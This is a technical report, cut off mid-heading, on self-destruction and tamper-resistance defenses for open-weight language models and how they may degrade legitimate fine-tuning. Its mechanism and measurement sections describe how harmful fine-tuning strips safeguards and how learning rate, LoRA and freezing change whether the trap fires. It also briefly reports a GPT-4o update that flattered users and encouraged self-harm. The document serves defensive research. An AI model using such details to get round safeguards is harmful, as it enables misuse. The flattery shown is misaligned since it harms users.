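# How Tamper-Triggered Degradation in Open-Weight AI Models Affects Legitimate Fine-Tuning

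## What tamper-triggered degradation is and whom it can affect

Tamper-triggered degradation is a loss of general ability that a developer builds into an AI language model before release. It occurs when someone later trains the model in a way that resembles training for harm. Researchers have proposed it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without the developer's involvement. Someone who retrains the model to help with malware, for example, should end up with a model too damaged to be useful for anything. But the damage is triggered by a pattern of change in the model's parameters. A hospital or security team that adapts the model also changes its parameters, and could trigger the damage too.

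The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to make harmful adaptation so difficult that an adversary would rather start from scratch, while leaving the model as useful as before for everything else. In a small experiment, they largely prevented an older type of language model, BERT, from learning to identify people's gender, without hurting its ability to learn to classify their professions. How much a defense harms people it was never aimed at depends on whether it can keep large models as useful as before for other real tasks.

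### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts them. The training program feeds in example text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the example a low probability and low when it predicted the example well. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with the next examples. In its simplest form, one step is:

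new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. At a high rate, the model learns new skills faster, but training is more likely to damage the ones it already has.

Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data to change what it knows or does. In full-parameter training, every weight can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full-parameter training adjusts all 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA run of rank 16 (the rank is the smaller dimension of the added matrices) trains 131,072, less than one per cent as many. This is why people with modest hardware like LoRA.

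Whoever downloads the model chooses the data, the learning rate, the number of steps and whether to use LoRA or full-parameter training. Each choice affects how far the weights move and in which direction. A developer who wants to avoid harming legitimate users has to design the defense for settings the developer will never see.

### Why developers want a defense in the weights

Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse dangerous requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, and more training can reverse it. Fine-tuning meant to remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous ability is called harmful fine-tuning. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that attackers have consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training within dozens of fine-tuning steps. Researchers who introduce tamper-resistant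 methods often claim resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack those methods, the best hold for several hundred steps. Even resistance to thousands of steps might offer little protection, since the same paper reports that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

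A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of GPT-4o was flattering users excessively and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI could restore the earlier version because the model ran on its own servers. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can ship input and output filters with the weights, but users can leave them off, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights at release.

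### Anchoring and self-destruction

An attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and still works. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen published defenses by which of these two properties they are designed to prevent, using two losses. Harmful loss measures how badly the model predicts answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss measures how badly it does on ordinary tasks. Twelve of the fifteen are anchoring defenses, which are designed to keep harmful loss high however long the attacker trains. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let harmful loss fall but are designed to make capability loss rise with it, so that the attacker gets a compliant model that no longer works well.

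Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Henderson and colleagues coined "self-destructing models", but their method works by impeding the harmful task, so Zloczower and colleagues class it as anchoring. Some methods combine anchoring and self-destruction, but only self-destruction produces tamper-triggered degradation by design. An anchoring defense that misfires would more plausibly leave a legitimate user with a model that learns slowly or badly than with a degraded one.

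Designers of self-destruction defenses do not intend to hurt ordinary users. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced one of the three, describes the goal as a model that can still be fine-tuned for benign tasks but resists harmful fine-tuning. However, the two kinds of training may be hard to distinguish by how they change the weights. Zloczower and colleagues note that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which suggests that harmless data sometimes changes the weights in ways that affect safety. This is a reason to expect the defenses to misfire on benign fine-tuning, though it does not show how often they would.

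### False positives and the people exposed to them

A false positive is a legitimate fine-tuning run that leaves the defended model worse than its matched run by more than a margin set in advance. The matched run is the same fine-tuning, with the same data and settings, on the undefended version of the model. Suppose a hospital's training brings the undefended model to 80 per cent on a test of clinical questions and the defended one to 71. If the evaluator had set the margin at two points, the nine-point gap would make this a false positive. If both versions had scored 71, the defense would not be to blame, and the hospital should check its data or learning rate. A defense has trainability if it passes this kind of test across harmless tasks, meaning that the defended model learns them about as well and as fast as the undefended one.

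Under this definition, users can notice that a fine-tuning run failed but can rarely show why. Fine-tuning goes wrong for many ordinary reasons, and only a matched run on an undefended copy can distinguish those from the defense. The hospital will usually have no such copy, because a developer who published one would give attackers exactly what the defense withholds.

Tamper-triggered degradation could hurt three groups the most. The first is hospitals, companies and researchers who adapt a general model to medicine by training it on clinical material. Developers ask them to do this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the documentation for a large open-weight model from a US company, warns against deploying the model in medicine "without additional fine-tuning, domain-specific validation, and human oversight". The purpose is harmless, but a clinical dataset will cover overdoses,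 poisons and infectious disease, which can overlap with the examples a developer used to represent harm.

Security researchers are in a more difficult position because their data may be the same as an attacker's. Training a model to recognise malicious code requires examples of it. Casper and colleagues describe offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as so closely intertwined that it is an open question whether developers can limit one by filtering training data without losing the other. They are discussing what a model learns before release, but the same problem applies to a defense that reacts to later training.

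Safety auditors imitate attackers on purpose. Their work includes capability elicitation, which means training or prompting a model to find out the most it can do. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, in order to judge the risk of releasing it. Thinking Machines Lab also ran a fine-tuning study to elicit Inkling's worst-case abilities. Such runs differ from harmful fine-tuning mainly in who does them and why. A defense that degrades an auditor's model is working as designed, but the result is still a false positive because the user is legitimate.

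By this reasoning, auditors should be the most exposed of the three groups and medical adapters the least. This ordering is an inference from what each group trains on, and it could be wrong if, for instance, a defense reacts more to the length of a fine-tuning run than to its data.

### Why a hosted service is different

Much of the intuition people bring to this subject comes from hosted services and does not carry over to open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that users reach only through the developer's own interface, so the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and can see who is using it for what. Some companies also sell fine-tuning on those terms. The customer uploads data, and the company does the training on its own machines. The company can check who the customer is, ask what the model is for, inspect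 the data and refuse the job. If it refuses a hospital by mistake, the hospital receives a written refusal and can write to the company. Henderson and colleagues point out that somebody has to monitor the service and pay to run it, but the provider can cut off a malicious user at any time and can just as easily reinstate a wrongly accused one.

A defense inside downloaded weights responds only to the changes that training makes to the model. It cannot take account of who is training the model or why, so a hospital and a poisoner who used the same data and settings would get the same result. The developer doesn't learn that the defense has been triggered. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that open-weight developers often lack any practical means to monitor, detect or remedy what happens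 downstream. The user gets no explanation either. The designers of one defense, CTRAP, train the collapsed model to output a fixed error token, but a user who had never heard of CTRAP would probably take this for a bug. The user also has no way to appeal, because the developer has no connection to the user's copy and could help only by supplying different weights.

A mistake by a hosted filter delays the customer, but the same mistake by a self-destruction defense ruins a finished training run, and the developer may then spend weeks looking for a fault in the wrong place.

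Hosted fine-tuning is not always available as a fallback. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, regularly grades AI companies, Google offered it for several Gemini models and Anthropic only for the older Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI had closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and was winding it down. Organisations that want their own model may turn to open weights partly for that reason.

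### Whether any released model has such a defense

The surveys, model cards and company policies available up to early December 2026 contain no record of a widely used open-weight model being released with a self-destruction defense, though the evidence is better for some periods than for others.

The evidence for 2025 is fairly good. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model family, as of October, from each of ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training of any kind, but caution that developers may have used it without documenting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) is more definite. It lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for every open-weight release it covers, including gpt-oss, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek's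 models.

The Institute's 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, repeats the verdict for Llama 4, Grok 1, the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series, and the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. It gives no verdict for gpt-oss or Google's newer Gemma 4. Some of its sources are also weak. The links for DeepSeek and Z.ai lead to models older than the ones under review, and the link for Mistral leads to a web search.

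The evidence from after June consists of individual documents. The card for Inkling, released on 15 July, mentions "mitigations" to reduce risk but doesn't name a tamper-resistant one. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) described reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or post-training as an active research question rather than an established solution. Developers who do cite a built-in safeguard tend to cite something other than tamper resistance. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a British government study from October, notes that developers have sometimes justified open release by saying they filtered dangerous material out of the original training data. Such filtering keeps a model from learning about a subject but doesn't add a trigger that responds to tampering. DeepSeek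 has taken a procedural approach. As 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company announced on 3 December that it will test every model intended for open release without its server-side guardrails, which are not released with the weights, and that an internal committee must approve the release of the more capable models.

A model card that doesn't mention a self-destruction defense is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, in January 2026. Nearly all had a card, but only three quarters had safety-specific fields, and a model's popularity had no meaningful relation to how thoroughly its developer documented it. A developer could in principle ship a self-destruction defense without disclosing it. That would be odd, though, because a hidden defense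 deters nobody and freedom to adapt the model is much of what these companies are selling. Mistral, answering criticism of its safety record in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), said that with open weights "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed".

The damage to legitimate users is therefore mostly potential, and estimates of it have to come from small research models. Zloczower and colleagues built their defended versions on models of seven and eight billion parameters, while Inkling has 975 billion. A defense that spares or harms legitimate users at one size may not do the same at the other.

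## What sets the defenses off

Before releasing a model with a self-destruction defense, the developer searches for weights at which the model works normally but from which further training in some directions breaks it. The developer then releases these as an ordinary list of weights, with no component that inspects training data and decides whether to act. The user's own training program does the damage. The trigger is therefore the direction in which training changes the weights, and the published methods differ mainly in how the developer picks that direction.

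### MLAC: blocking a single task

Henderson and colleagues called their approach task blocking. The developer names one harmful task and one desired task, collects data for both, and looks for weights from which the harmful task is no easier to learn than from scratch. Henderson and colleagues measured this by taking the best score an adversary could reach by fine-tuning the blocked model on a given number of examples, then subtracting the best score the adversary could reach starting from random weights. A result of zero or less means the released model does not reduce the amount of data the adversary needs.

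Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack: it fine-tunes a copy of the current model on the harmful task for K steps and keeps the weights from each step. The outer loop then updates the original weights so that the harmful task goes badly at all of those points while the desired task still goes well:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of (desired-task loss − average harmful-task loss over the K simulated steps)

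MLAC strengthens the simulated attacker as it runs by tuning the attacker's learning rate and output layer. It also recalibrates the attacker's outputs before computing the loss, because in a two-way classification, a model that is always wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that is always right, since the attacker can flip the answers.

The simulation was essential. When Henderson and colleagues set K to zero, removing the harmful information from the weights without anticipating later training, an adversary could fine-tune the model as if it had no defense. With 16 simulated steps, the adversary did little better than with random weights, even after up to 1,000 steps of training.

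MLAC impedes only a task that the developer has identified in advance. Henderson and colleagues left open whether a blocked model stays easy to fine-tune for other purposes. Later defenses target harmful behavior in general, and they degrade the model's general ability instead of just its performance on one task. More kinds of legitimate fine-tuning can therefore go wrong, and the damage is greater when they do.

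### SEAM: opposing the gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that works directly on the gradients instead of simulating an attacker. The developer needs a harmful dataset and a benign one. The paper uses 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public collection that covers fourteen categories of harm, and 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset. At any setting of the weights, the harmful data give one gradient, g_h, and the benign data give another, g_b.

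Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree: it is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Each training step moves the weights against a gradient. If g_h and g_b point in opposite directions, a step that makes the model better at harmful answers must make it worse at ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model toward that condition by minimizing

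L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

L_unlearn is the model's loss on the harmful answers with the sign reversed, so minimizing it makes those answers less likely. L_refuse is the loss on refusals to the same harmful questions, which Wang and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. They set α to 1 and β to 0.01.

The cosine term makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, and the other two terms support it. Unlearning puts the released model further from harmful behavior, so an attacker has to take more fine-tuning steps, each of which does damage. The refusal term keeps the model usable during unlearning, which would otherwise degrade it. Wang and colleagues tested these roles by removing the terms one at a time. Without the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning left general ability largely intact. Without the unlearning term, the damage was milder, and without the refusal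 term, the model did little better than guessing.

The strength of the trap depends sharply on β. Attacks on models built with different β values used harmful data and a learning rate of 0.0001. At a β of 0.0001, the attack produced a harmful model that still scored 47.3 per cent on general ability, the average of four standard multiple-choice tests. At 0.001, the same attack reduced general ability to 25.1 per cent, close to chance. A developer who wants a milder trap may therefore have only a narrow range of β values that trigger it without destroying the model.

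Minimizing the cosine between two gradients would normally require second derivatives, which take too much computation for models with billions of weights. SEAM estimates them by nudging the weights slightly and recomputing the gradients. When Wang and colleagues made the nudge much too small or too large, they either damaged the model before release or weakened the trap.

The SEAM paper also checks whether harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. For selected blocks of weights, it plots gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches. The two groups are mixed together in the undefended model but lie more than 90 degrees apart in the SEAM models. The main plot leaves out the axis along which the two groups already differed in every model. The plot supports the proposed mechanism, but it does not give the cosine between harmful and benign gradients for the whole model, which a developer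 would need to predict false positives.

### CTRAP: simulating one harmful step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, return to the simulated attack but shorten it to a single step. They also choose exactly how the model should break: it should output one fixed token, such as the word "error", whatever the input. Their collapse loss measures how far a model is from doing so on ordinary dialogue:

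L_collapse(θ) = average over positions in the text of −log p(fixed token | preceding text; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The loss is low when the model gives the fixed token a high probability everywhere. The developer must not minimize it at the released weights, because that would produce a broken model. CTRAP minimizes it one harmful step away:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − s · ∇L_harm(θ))

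L_align is the ordinary training loss for safe and helpful answers, ∇L_harm is the gradient on harmful examples, s is the size of the simulated step, and λ is the weight of the trap. In each round of training, the program computes the harmful gradient, takes the simulated step, and measures how close the resulting weights are to collapse. It then adjusts the real weights so that the next simulated step would bring them closer to collapse, while L_align keeps the real model working.

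The trap worked best at one of the five scales of change (s) that Yi and colleagues tested. They attacked each resulting model with 100 harmful examples. At their preferred value of 0.1, a classifier judged 2.2 per cent of the model's responses harmful, compared with 12.2 per cent at 0.01 and 10.8 per cent at 0.5. They suggest that a step of the wrong size fails to imitate a real attack. If so, whether a legitimate run with overlapping data triggers the trap might also depend on how its settings compare with the developer's guess, though they did not test this.

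Anyone monitoring a CTRAP model should interpret the collapse loss carefully. Yi and colleagues describe a plot in which it rises during harmful fine-tuning, and they take the rise as a sign that the trap has fired. But by their formula, the loss should fall as the model collapses. Their sample output, almost entirely the word "error", is consistent with the formula, so the plot or its description probably uses a different quantity.

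Even fine-tuning on purely harmful data does not always cause a collapse. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B at a learning rate of 0.0001, its general ability fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent, and the model became highly compliant with harmful requests.

### SDD: teaching irrelevant answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, put the whole defense in the training data and use no special loss function. They took about 8,000 harmful instructions across fourteen categories and paired each with a well-written answer to an unrelated question. A request for help with cyberbullying, for example, might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A program then compared each instruction with its answer and replaced any answer that was too closely related. They used standard fine-tuning to train the model on these pairs for 500 steps at a very low learning rate.

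Chen and colleagues explain the trap as a result of the attacker's own training, which makes the attacker's answer to a harmful prompt more likely relative to the model's original answer. In an ordinary model, the original answer is a refusal, so the training removes only the refusal. An SDD model instead responds to harmful prompts with good general writing, and Chen and colleagues argue that making this writing less likely damages the model's ability to answer any prompt well.

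The argument has a gap, because making a biography less likely as a reply to a question about bullying need not make it less likely as a reply to a request for a biography. Whether it does depends on how the two cases share the model's weights. Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it concerns a simplified model of learning and shows only that general ability falls under some conditions.

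Their measurements are more persuasive. After malicious fine-tuning, the SDD version of Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 33.0 to 13.8 per cent on OpenBookQA, a science test. But their table gives no result for the undefended model after the same training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the training would have done without the defense. Other evidence suggests that the defense did much of it. When Wang and colleagues trained the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful data in their main experiment, its average ability stayed within two points of its starting level, though they used different data and settings.

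If Chen and colleagues are right about why SDD's trap works, some legitimate fine-tuning could also set it off, because the new answers do not have to be harmful. A moderation team might train the model to answer the same prompts with the label "harassment", and a cautious company might train it to answer them with firmer refusals. Either kind of training would make the irrelevant answers less likely, just as training on an attacker's data would. Chen and colleagues did not test either case.

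### TokenBuncher: defending against reinforcement learning

An attacker can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. The attacker needs harmful questions but no harmful answers. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that defenses designed for training on written examples gave little protection against reinforcement learning.

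TokenBuncher removes the variety that reinforcement learning depends on. It trains the model to have very low entropy on harmful questions, which means the model concentrates its probability on very few possible next tokens and produces nearly the same safe answer each time. If all the answers get the same score, the attacker's training program has no better answer to reinforce.

A second part, the Token Noiser, makes the method close to a self-destruct mechanism. It adds small random disturbances to the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never choose in reply to a harmful question. The disturbances are harmless while those tokens stay improbable. As an attacker's training makes the tokens more likely, the disturbances grow and the model's answers degrade. The trigger is a shift in the model's preferences on harmful questions. A security team might also cause this shift by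 using reinforcement learning on the same kind of question for defensive work.

### TAR and the four loss templates

Some defenses that anticipate an attacker try to preserve the safeguard rather than break the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR, an anchoring defense closely related to MLAC. TAR first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as making the model forget hazardous biology, then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps and updates the original weights so that the safeguard survives. A second loss keeps the model's internal activity on harmless text close to what it was before.

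For hazardous knowledge, TAR changes MLAC's objective because it failed on larger models. Training the model to maximize the attacker's loss raised that loss sharply for the first few simulated steps, but it then dropped back. TAR instead trains for high entropy after the attack, so that the model remains unsure what comes next in a hazardous text. Entropy stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

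In tests on Llama-3-8B, the undefended model answered 70.5 per cent of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The TAR model's post-attack score averaged 35.2 per cent across up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Even before anyone fine-tuned the model, the safeguard lowered its accuracy in other subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

Zloczower and colleagues place these methods in a wider scheme of four loss templates, each of which adds something to an ordinary alignment loss, which trains the model to be both safe and useful. The first two templates produce only anchoring defenses. For example, Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing while its internal activity is disturbed, and RepNoise pushes the model's internal response to harmful text toward random noise.

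| Template | What the developer adds to the alignment loss | Examples | Intended effect of later harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robust basin | The worst alignment loss within a small range of disturbances | Vaccine | Refusals persist |
| 2. Information removal | A penalty on useful internal structure for harmful text | RepNoise | Little to build on |
| 3. Look-ahead | A loss measured after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, CTRAP | Little progress (MLAC, TAR) or collapse (CTRAP) |
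| 4. Coupling | A link between progress on harm and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD | General ability falls |

The third template can serve either strategy. TAR and CTRAP both simulate an attack, but TAR requires the safeguard to survive it, while CTRAP requires the model to be useless afterward. The developer of a look-ahead defense has to guess both the attacker's data and the attacker's settings. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's protection was uneven against LoRA-style training and against learning rates unlike those in the simulation. A coupling defense depends on the examples the developer chose to represent harm and benefit, but not on a particular simulated run.

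### Content: which way the data push the weights

The content of the fine-tuning data determines the direction in which training moves the weights, and the intensity of training (the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of weights that can change) determines how far they move. People often don't separate the two when they say that a defense "reacts to harmful fine-tuning." SEAM has the most detailed published measurements of both, nearly all of them from attacks.

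To test the effect of content, Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary Alpaca data. With 20 per cent harmful data and a learning rate of 0.00005, the SEAM model's general ability was 50.8 per cent, almost exactly what it had been before. With purely harmful data at the same rate, it fell to 42.7 per cent. A 20 per cent share was enough to strip most of the safeguards from the undefended model. Ordinary data can therefore keep a substantial amount of harmful data from setting off the defense, at least at this learning rate.

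The effect was much smaller when the full set of harmful examples was kept and a loss on ordinary data was added with a weight of 0.2. General ability then ended at 44.6 per cent, less than two points above the purely harmful run. Adding a little general data may therefore do little to prevent the degradation if most of the training still pushes the model toward harmful behavior.

Subjects that the developer left out also set off the defense. Wang and colleagues built SEAM with seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. At a learning rate of 0.0001, general ability fell to 33.7 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent in the main experiment, where the defense covered all the categories. At twice that rate, it fell to 26.6 per cent. This helps developers, who cannot list every harm in advance. But legitimate users cannot fully predict which runs are at risk from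 the list of subjects in the proxy harmful data, the examples the developer used to stand for harm.

It is unclear which feature shared by the two halves of BeaverTails triggers the defense. Every attack example pairs a harmful question with a compliant answer, so the defense may respond to compliance with malicious requests rather than to dangerous subject matter. In that case, fine-tuning on a clinical dataset about overdoses could be fairly safe, but fine-tuning on an auditor's dataset would risk triggering the defense. Testing this would require data on dangerous subjects without malicious requests, and data with malicious requests on mild subjects.

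Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the gradients during attacks, which made almost no difference. At a learning rate of 0.0001, general ability was 25.8 per cent without noise and 24.8 per cent with the most noise they tried. They conclude that the defense does not depend on the exact harmful gradient. This conclusion is narrower than it may appear, because random noise tends to average out over many steps and leaves the overall direction harmful. A clinical dataset would shift the direction consistently, so the noise test provides little evidence about how the defense would respond to one.

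### Intensity: how far training moves the weights

Training a SEAM model on harmful data does more damage at higher learning rates. In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps and repeated each setting 20 times. They later ran much longer attacks at much lower learning rates, which a cautious attacker might use to try to avoid triggering the defense. The table combines both sets of results and adds the product of learning rate and steps, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. The model scored about 51 per cent on general ability before the attacks.

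| Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps | General ability afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 45.5 |
| 0.00002 | 250 | 0.005 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 250 | 0.0125 | 42.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 0.0125 | 40.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 0.0125 | 39.2 |
| 0.00008 | 250 | 0.02 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 250 | 0.025 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 250 | 0.05 | 26.6 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 25.7 |
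| 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0625 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 25.0 |

The product explains the results better than either number alone. Three runs with a product of 0.0125 ended within four points of one another, although their learning rates differed by a factor of fifty. A low learning rate therefore delays the damage but does not prevent it. The product is only a guide, since it does not account for how often training reverses direction, and the results for the two smallest products are in the wrong order.

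The damage can also grow much faster than the product. When the product rose from 0.02 to 0.025, general ability dropped by more than 13 points, to about the level of guessing. Someone whose data pushed in the harmful direction could complete a short trial run without trouble and then ruin the model by raising the learning rate by a quarter.

Intense training alone was not enough to cause the collapse, since the undefended model went through the same 250-step attacks and never fell below 49.7 per cent on average. The sweep over learning rates used only harmful data, so it does not show whether intense training on harmless or borderline data could also set off the trap.

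The same training settings can degrade one model far more than another. At a learning rate of 0.00005, harmful training lowered the score of the SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.2 to 35.5 per cent, but lowered that of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B only from 51.0 to 47.2 per cent. A developer therefore cannot publish one safe learning rate for a whole family of models after testing only one of them.

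LoRA reduces the damage but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues ran two LoRA attacks that changed only two kinds of weight block in each layer, and general ability ended at 48.6 and 47.7 per cent. When the same attacks changed seven kinds of block, general ability ended at 45.3 and 43.6 per cent. Freezing layers also reduced the damage in some cases. With layers 10 to 20 frozen, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left general ability at 37.3 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent without freezing, but at 0.0002 the model still collapsed.

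A legitimate user with overlapping data can limit the harm, for example by using LoRA on a few blocks, a low learning rate and a short run, but each of these also limits how much the model can learn. Wang and colleagues describe attackers as having to choose between training too weakly to succeed and training hard enough to destroy the model. A security team whose data push the weights in the same direction would face the same choice.

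### Gradient overlap: an illustration

A simplified calculation shows how content and intensity combine. The numbers in it are invented, and nobody has measured them on a real defended model. Consider one small training step. Let a be the part of the step that follows the harmful data's downhill direction, and b the part that follows the benign data's downhill direction. Any remainder is perpendicular to both. Let c be the cosine between the harmful and benign gradients. To a first approximation:

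change in benign loss = −(step length) × (length of benign gradient) × (ac + b)

Benign loss falls only if ac + b is positive. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

Suppose a defense has produced a cosine of −0.8. A run with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 gives 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.3 = −0.18, so it does damage. A run with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 gives 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.5 = +0.34, so it is safe. On an undefended model with a cosine of +0.2, the first run, with the same a and b, gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.42, so it would improve the model.

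The content of the fine-tuning determines a and b, which determine the sign of the result, while its intensity determines the total length of the steps and therefore the size of the effect. Training harder does more damage if the sign is negative. If the sign is positive, it should do no damage until the weights have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

The formula fits the two experiments in which Wang and colleagues combined harmful and ordinary data. If the two gradients have equal length, a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data corresponds to a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so the result is positive for any cosine. In the experiment, this mixture left general ability intact. Purely harmful training with an added benign loss of weight 0.2 corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0.2, so the result is negative whenever the cosine is below −0.2. In that experiment, the added loss barely helped preserve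 general ability.

The formula does not include intent. A hospital's value of a depends on how much its clinical text pushes the weights the way the developer's harmful examples did, and the hospital cannot calculate a without those examples.

The formula also suggests why a user might miss the damage. It describes loss on the developer's benign data, but a training program normally reports loss on the user's own data. A small step against the gradient of the user's loss lowers that loss, whatever happens to the model's general ability. A hospital could therefore see its training loss fall steadily while the model lost abilities that its clinical data did not require, and would find out only by testing those abilities separately during the run.

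## What the developers' own tests show about benign fine-tuning

The developers of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD each tested whether a defended model could still learn harmless tasks, which Henderson and colleagues had left to later work. All three groups concluded that legitimate users would lose little or nothing. Chen and colleagues write that people who fine-tune an SDD model on benign data "will experience no adverse effects".

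The published results support that conclusion for easy, plainly harmless tasks learned at low learning rates, but they are weak evidence about anything more demanding. Every test in these papers has at least one gap that could hide a false positive: it has no matched run, it measures performance only on the new task, its data are very different from the developer's proxy harmful data, or its training is too gentle to change the weights much.

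### Scores on standard tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM and undefended versions of Llama-2-7B on four tasks common in this field. In an appendix, they added three groups of subjects from MMLU. They trained the models on the questions in MMLU's test split and scored them on its much smaller validation split.

| Task | Undefended (%) | SEAM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.0 | 94.4 | +0.4 |
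| AGNEWS (topics of news stories) | 90.0 | 89.7 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 18.8 | 17.3 | −1.5 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 40.4 | 43.7 | +3.3 |
| MMLU, maths and logic | 44.7 | 43.3 | −1.4 |
| MMLU, medicine | 51.2 | 51.8 | +0.6 |
| MMLU, law and politics | 52.8 | 53.5 | +0.7 |

None of these runs would count as a false positive with a margin of two points. The two largest losses are both in mathematics. SEAM may slightly impair reasoning, or the losses may be noise. Wang and colleagues repeated their main attacks 20 times but report only one figure for each benign task.

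The medical result is encouraging but limited, because the training data had little in common with SEAM's harmful examples, in which someone asks for help with wrongdoing and gets it. The data were exam questions in subjects such as anatomy, psychology and clinical knowledge.

Yi and colleagues covered more models, and fine-tuned three of them on 500 examples from each of three tasks. They compared the CTRAP version of each model with a version that had ordinary safety training but no trap. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, first without the trap and then with it.

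| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.7 → 92.3 | 85.9 → 85.9 | 10.9 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 92.4 → 94.5 | 84.2 → 82.4 | 60.5 → 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.0 → 94.2 | 86.6 → 86.5 | 50.7 → 53.8 |
| Average | 93.0 → 93.7 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 40.7 → 40.7 |

The identical GSM8K averages that Yi and colleagues cite as a sign that the trap does no harm combine a loss of 3.0 points on Qwen2-7B with a gain of 3.1 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's gain doesn't help someone who downloads Qwen2-7B. With a two-point margin, the Qwen2-7B loss counts as one false positive in nine comparisons. But Yi and colleagues scored GSM8K on only 1,000 questions, so few that chance could produce a three-point gap, and someone would need to repeat the run before attributing the loss to the trap.

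SST2, which tests whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, is too easy to reveal much. A model could probably lose a good deal of knowledge and still score above 90 per cent. Yi and colleagues compared six training methods, including one without a defense, and every method scored between 90.1 and 94.5 per cent on every model. When they varied the weight of the trap a hundredfold, accuracy stayed between 91.3 and 92.9 per cent. GSM8K is harder, but Llama-2-7B scores so low on it that its accuracy has little room to fall. The GSM8K results for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B are therefore the most informative in the CTRAP table, but they conflict.

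### Which undefended model to compare with

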